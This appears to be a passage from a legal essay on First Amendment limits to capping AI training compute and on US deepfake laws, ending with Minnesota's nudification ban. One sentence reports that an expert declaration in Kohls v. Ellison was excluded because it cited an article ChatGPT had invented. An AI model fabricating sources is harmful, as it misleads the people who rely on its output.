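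The third law bans any model that discusses abortion. It is content-based, so the O'Brien test would not apply and the law would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny. It also has little to do with computing, since a company could comply by training an enormous model to refuse the subject. If the banned subject were how to make nerve agents, the government would have a compelling interest and might win, especially if the ban covered working instructions but not the history of chemical warfare.

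### Safety laws and their critics

In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone create weapons that cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against misuse. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defended the bill against free-speech objections but took no position on whether it was good policy. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

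The essay argues that model weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no person writes them or can read them. It largely agrees with Salib about AI outputs, treats general AI systems as tools for expression, and concludes that the bill would pass intermediate scrutiny. Under such a law, a developer might have to shelve a model it could not make safe. The essay compares this to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies.

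That comparison works well for a safety rule, but the essay gives less support to a flat cap on computing. Under SB 1047, a developer could release a model of any size after showing that it was safe enough. The essay concedes that the law might fail even a permissive test if California rejected all safety certifications without reading them. A flat cap would treat developers in much the same way, because showing that a model was safe would not exempt them.

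Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It describes large language models as "models of expressive activity" with a clear claim to count as pure speech, which would mean strict scrutiny. It concludes only that lawmakers should be more careful about what exactly they are regulating, not that government can't regulate AI systems. The claim to pure speech is easier to accept for a model's answers than for the model itself, because people don't read weights and a training run communicates nothing until someone questions the finished model.

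Barthold replies to that with a 1959 case about a Los Angeles bookseller. The Supreme Court refused to let the city hold him responsible for an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it. It reasoned that he would otherwise stock only books he had inspected, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold infers that the government may not restrict what people can learn from AI by pressuring the companies that supply it. This argument is strong against the ban on models that discuss abortion but weaker against a neutral cap on computing, because the bookseller's case arose from the contents of a book.

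Other writers on weights mostly side with the government, with some reservations. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, a researcher could publish a method for training a model above the cap even though nobody could lawfully use it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way. In older cases about film and parade licenses, courts have insisted on definite standards, quick decisions and prompt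 judicial review.

### Proposals and orders in 2026

No American law appears to cap the size of a training run, but some prominent people now want the government to be able to stop or delay one. In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined federal legislation for the most advanced models (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The legislation would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day wait of its own (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Those steps raise no First Amendment issue because the company chose them.

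A compulsory waiting period would be easier to defend than the cap in Villasenor's thought experiment. It would restrict computation used to improve another model, which counts as functional under his test, and the public could still use the stronger model in the meantime. A power to block particular training runs is more worrying, because officials could use it against a company they dislike. The digital-rights group EFF already accuses the Pentagon of acting against Anthropic to punish it for not cooperating. Londono (2026) warns more generally in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

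The government came closest to limiting the use of a large model in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law. Just Security noted that it covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued the government.

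The order might have failed the first part of the O'Brien test, because it was doubtful whether export law gave the department this power. An analysis published by the Harvard Law Review noted that the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, an exception that reflects First Amendment values. Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exception.

In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* that the administration had not published the framework it now uses to review models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers. If courts come to treat releasing a model as speech, an unpublished framework will be very hard to defend, because nobody can check whether its standards are definite.

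As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment allows a limit on training or on the size of models. The discussion at the 2024 session for congressional staff included a warning that courts would be slow to respond and that their answers would probably be unclear.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Some state legislators want to make limits on computing harder to impose. Montana's governor signed the first right-to-compute law on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard is effectively strict scrutiny, whereas a neutral cap would probably face only intermediate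 scrutiny under the First Amendment.

The act may also cover much more than expression. Its definition of computational resources includes sensors, networks and hardware, so it could protect the software in a driverless car, which Villasenor places outside the First Amendment. But the act's test applies to restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and that phrase is ambiguous. It could describe every restriction, which would make the act very broad, or it could limit the act to restrictions that infringe those rights, in which case a Montana judge would still have to decide when computing is expressive. The legislature's findings, which mention "any restrictions", favor the broad reading.

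In another respect the act is much weaker than the First Amendment. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or pass a cap that overrides it. In practice it mainly restrains state agencies, counties and cities, and it appears in Montana's code under state agency actions affecting private property. It has no effect on federal law. A state constitution can give lasting protection. The owners of the New York bookshop lost in the US Supreme Court, then won in the state's highest court under the state constitution.

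A cap might survive even under the act. The legislators' list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud but is not exclusive, and in the preamble they acknowledge concern that powerful computing may endanger public health and safety. The government would have more trouble showing that no less restrictive measure would work.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that writes model bills for state legislators, offers a *Right to Compute Act* in nearly the same words. In its testimony, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), the trade group NetChoice supported a similar bill because it would establish "a strict scrutiny standard". The bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio bill left a House committee in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*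 (2025). As introduced, it expressly restrained only state agencies and local governments, and left the legislature free to cap computing.

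## Why deepfake laws are hard to write

Most deepfake laws apply to particular videos and recordings, not to the computing used to make them. In his February 2019 commentary, Villasenor wrote that it is very hard to draft a law specifically about deepfakes that neither conflicts with the First Amendment nor repeats existing law. On the Brookings podcast that August, he said that legislators could fairly easily write a law that curbed malicious deepfakes, but that it would be difficult to do so without violating the First Amendment. He also wanted evidence that existing law had failed before anyone added to it, and he had seen none.

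### The remedies that already existed

Villasenor lists six kinds of claim that the target of a deepfake might bring, but he does not explain what each requires. A brief outline of each follows.

| Claim | What the target must usually show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Someone copied footage or a photograph that the target owns | The photographer or broadcaster is usually the owner, and the fair use doctrine may excuse a parody |
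| Right of publicity | Someone used the target's name or likeness without consent, usually for commercial gain | State laws differ, and most leave room for news, satire and fiction |
| Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal trademark law | A misleading use in commerce is likely to make people think the target endorses a product or service | A fake that sells nothing rarely qualifies |
| Defamation | A false statement of fact damaged the target's reputation, and the publisher was at fault | A labeled fake may state no fact, and public figures must prove knowledge or recklessness |
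| False light | Wide publicity gave a false impression of the target that a reasonable person would find highly offensive | Some states, including Minnesota, do not recognize the claim |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct caused severe distress, deliberately or recklessly | Few cases are extreme enough, and public figures must also prove a knowing or reckless falsehood |

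With any of these claims, the target has to find whoever made the fake and pay for a lawsuit. Suing the website instead seldom works, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Villasenor acknowledges that obstacle but opposes weakening Section 230 because he thinks that would badly damage the rest of the internet. He also accepts that legal remedies generally come after the harm. A candidate who wins damages a year after an election cannot change its result.

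The list therefore protects some people much better than others. A senator shown taking a bribe in a realistic fake has a good claim for defamation, but a student whose classmates put her face in a pornographic video and label it fake may have little except a claim for emotional distress.

### Two bills from 2018 and 2019

Villasenor illustrates the problem of repetition with S.3805, a Senate bill from December 2018 that expired without passing. It would have made it a crime to create a deepfake intending to distribute it and thereby facilitate a crime or a tort (a wrong for which one person can sue another). Villasenor quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who thought the bill mostly added "a federal criminal law hammer" to conduct that was already a crime or a tort.

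The bill prohibited what existing law already prohibited, but it would have made the punishment harsher. Someone who made a defamatory deepfake could have gone to federal prison, while in most states the worst likely outcome was a civil judgment. A heavier punishment raises free-speech worries of its own.

As an example of a conflict with free speech, Villasenor cites a New York bill that would have restricted certain uses of a "digital replica" of a person and made a person's persona their property, even after death. Disney objected that the bill would interfere with its right to tell stories about real people and events. Disney has a financial interest in that argument, but it also holds for a novelist or documentary maker with no money at stake.

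New York passed a much narrower law in 2020. It covers digital replicas of dead performers in certain kinds of production, and a clear disclaimer is enough to avoid liability. It also lets people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. So the legislature was able to write a more precise law, but that law doesn't cover most deepfakes.

### Parody, the Dalí museum and remedies outside the law

Villasenor does not believe that the First Amendment protects every deepfake. "There are certainly lines that can be crossed," he said on the podcast. But he would keep educational deepfakes lawful. A Florida museum devoted to Salvador Dalí had made a deepfake of the painter that talked to visitors about his work, and Villasenor saw no sense in a rule that would remove it. He would also allow parody, even if the person mocked is unhappy, as long as nobody uses it deceptively.

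In 1988 the Supreme Court protected a parody crueler than most deepfakes. It ruled against the preacher Jerry Falwell, who had sued *Hustler* magazine over a mock advertisement in which he described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. The jury had found that no reasonable reader would take the ad as fact. Realistic deepfakes make that finding harder to reach, because a parody in the target's own voice can fool people. The podcast's host said that a campaign could smear an opponent with a video and then call it a parody. Villasenor thought a campaign would more likely tacitly encourage its supporters to do it.

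Because the law is slow and limited, he also looks to detection software and public awareness. He expects detection to lag behind the best fakes, and it doesn't help when people share a video without checking it. He hopes awareness will lead viewers to pause when a politician appears to do something out of character, since reliable evidence of a fake usually emerges within days or hours. That may be too slow in the last days of a campaign. The case for relying on awareness is also weaker because, as he concedes, a video can be powerful even when viewers know it is fake, and people who learn about deepfakes begin to distrust genuine videos too.

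### California's two election laws

Despite the difficulty of writing them, more than half the states had laws on deepfakes in elections by the end of 2025, and nearly all had laws that covered sexual deepfakes. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that before the midterms there were still no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

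California's laws faced the most thorough challenge. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advertisement, labeled as parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute write in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that he sued within minutes.

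The first law, AB 2839, let anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue the person who posted it. It covered realistic fakes reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to falsely undermine confidence in the result. Parodists could avoid liability only by adding a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, calling it a "hammer instead of a scalpel", according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction* (2024).

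Mendez issued his final ruling in August 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech about elections and punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. He agreed that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, but held that the state had less restrictive options, including fact-checking, public education and existing claims such as defamation, copyright and invasion of privacy. The disclaimer did not solve the problem, because it would have filled the whole screen in many videos and "would kill the joke".

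He also found the law too vague. A fake in which a candidate calls for open borders might repel some voters and attract others, so nobody could know in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate. The state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. The order protects only Kohls and the other named plaintiffs.

Villasenor had treated conflict with the First Amendment and repetition of existing law as separate faults, but this ruling connects them. Under strict scrutiny, a new law violates the First Amendment if existing law already deals with the problem, because the state then has a less restrictive option.

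Mendez's confidence in existing law is open to question, however. A fake video of officials stuffing a ballot box may not defame any particular person. One of the state's examples was robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million under caller ID rules, but only after the primary, and a state jury later acquitted him of voter suppression.

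Mendez suggested that California could instead ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or let only candidates who had been harmed sue. The first idea is more promising, because a court can easily check the date of an election and nobody needs to lie about it to make a political point. But such a ban would not cover most of the deepfakes that worried the legislature.

The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes that users reported. Platforms had 36 hours to respond to a report and 72 hours to remove a fake that met the definition. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez struck down the law because it conflicted with Section 230. He did not rule on the First Amendment.

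California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. It argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no editorial choice about what to remove. In the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), the company replies that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's choices, and that platforms would still have to judge which videos qualify. Other challengers have asked the court to rule on the First Amendment as well. The court had apparently not decided the case by early December 2026.

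### Minnesota and Montana

Since 2023, it has been a crime in Minnesota to share a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent shortly before an election with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A state or local candidate who breaks the law can also lose the office.

Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video after Elon Musk reposted it without the parody label. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court held that the law did not threaten Kohls, because a reasonable person would not believe a video labeled as parody. Franson could sue, since her unlabeled repost was arguably illegal, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction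 against a law she had voted for. The court did not address whether the law is constitutional.

Read that way, the Minnesota law distinguishes parody from deception much as Villasenor does. It still does not fully protect parodists, because a label can disappear when someone else shares the video.

Minnesota also had trouble in this case with its evidence on whether other remedies work. It submitted an expert's statement that counter-speech could not keep up with deepfakes, but the judge excluded the statement because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

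X is suing separately over the same law. In December 2025, a judge denied its early request for a ruling because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*). The state has asked the court to dismiss X's amended complaint for the same reason (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). The courts have put the Kohls case on hold for possible coordination with X's.

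Challengers did better in Montana, where state law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that in September 2026 a federal judge barred the state from enforcing the law against a former legislator and a political committee, which left them free to run their advertisements before the November election. A disclaimer requirement is much milder than a ban, so the ruling is a bad sign for states that hoped labels would solve the constitutional problem.

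### Sexual deepfakes

Laws on sexual deepfakes are more likely to avoid Villasenor's dilemma. They protect an identifiable victim, they seldom affect political debate, and they fill a gap left by older remedies. A disclaimer does little for the victim, who suffers even if every viewer knows the video is fake. Virginia filled this gap simply in July 2019, a month before Villasenor's podcast, by extending its existing ban on sharing intimate images without consent to cover fakes.

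State courts had begun to uphold bans on sharing real sexual images without consent. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld one under strict scrutiny, in the case of a man who had used a former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video and then shared it. But those rulings relied heavily on privacy, and a fake does not reveal anything private. A state can argue defamation instead if people believe the fake, but if nobody does, it has to argue that using someone's face in this way is a serious harm in itself. Most people would agree, but the Supreme Court has not said so. The nearest precedent is from 2002, when the Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real children. It did not rule on images altered to show identifiable children, but observed that these do affect real children's interests.

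The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. For fakes of adults, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image does not depict a matter of public concern. The act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and gave them until May 2026 to set up a system for this. Section 230 was an obstacle for California, but it is not one for this act because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes.

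The criminal part is probably constitutional in most cases, and it adds to existing law because the victim does not have to find the culprit or pay for a lawsuit. The removal part addresses Villasenor's complaint that legal remedies come too late, but it faces the more serious free-speech objections. Critics such as EFF warned that platforms would take down lawful images because they risk penalties for leaving an image up but not for removing too much. The act sets no penalty for false requests and does not require platforms to hear from the person who posted the image.

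The act's removal provision also lacks an exception for matters of public concern. In July 2025, the cartoon *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic fake of Trump walking naked through a desert. A prosecution over a scene like that would almost certainly fail, but a platform that received a removal request might not want to risk keeping it up. In March 2025, Trump had told Congress he planned to use the law himself. No appeals court appears to have ruled on the act.

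Minnesota has gone further and targeted the tools. In May 2026 its legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification", the use of software to make realistic nude images of real people (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). Companies that provide the technology face fines of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in July, arguing that the ban is content-based and covers too much lawful speech (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The Attorney General's Office answered in court that xAI had effectively conceded that many applications of the ban are constitutional. The federal Justice Department sided with xAI (Raw Story, *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law*, 2026).

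In September Judge Donovan Frank let the state enforce the ban while the case continues, largely because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI filed a notice of appeal.

A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California, because California had restricted political speech. Minnesota's subject matter is easier to defend, but a ban on a tool is harder to defend than a ban on sharing the images. Banning the tool can prevent the harm altogether, which a lawsuit over a published image cannot, but it also gives companies a reason to block more than the law requires. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared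 the fines.
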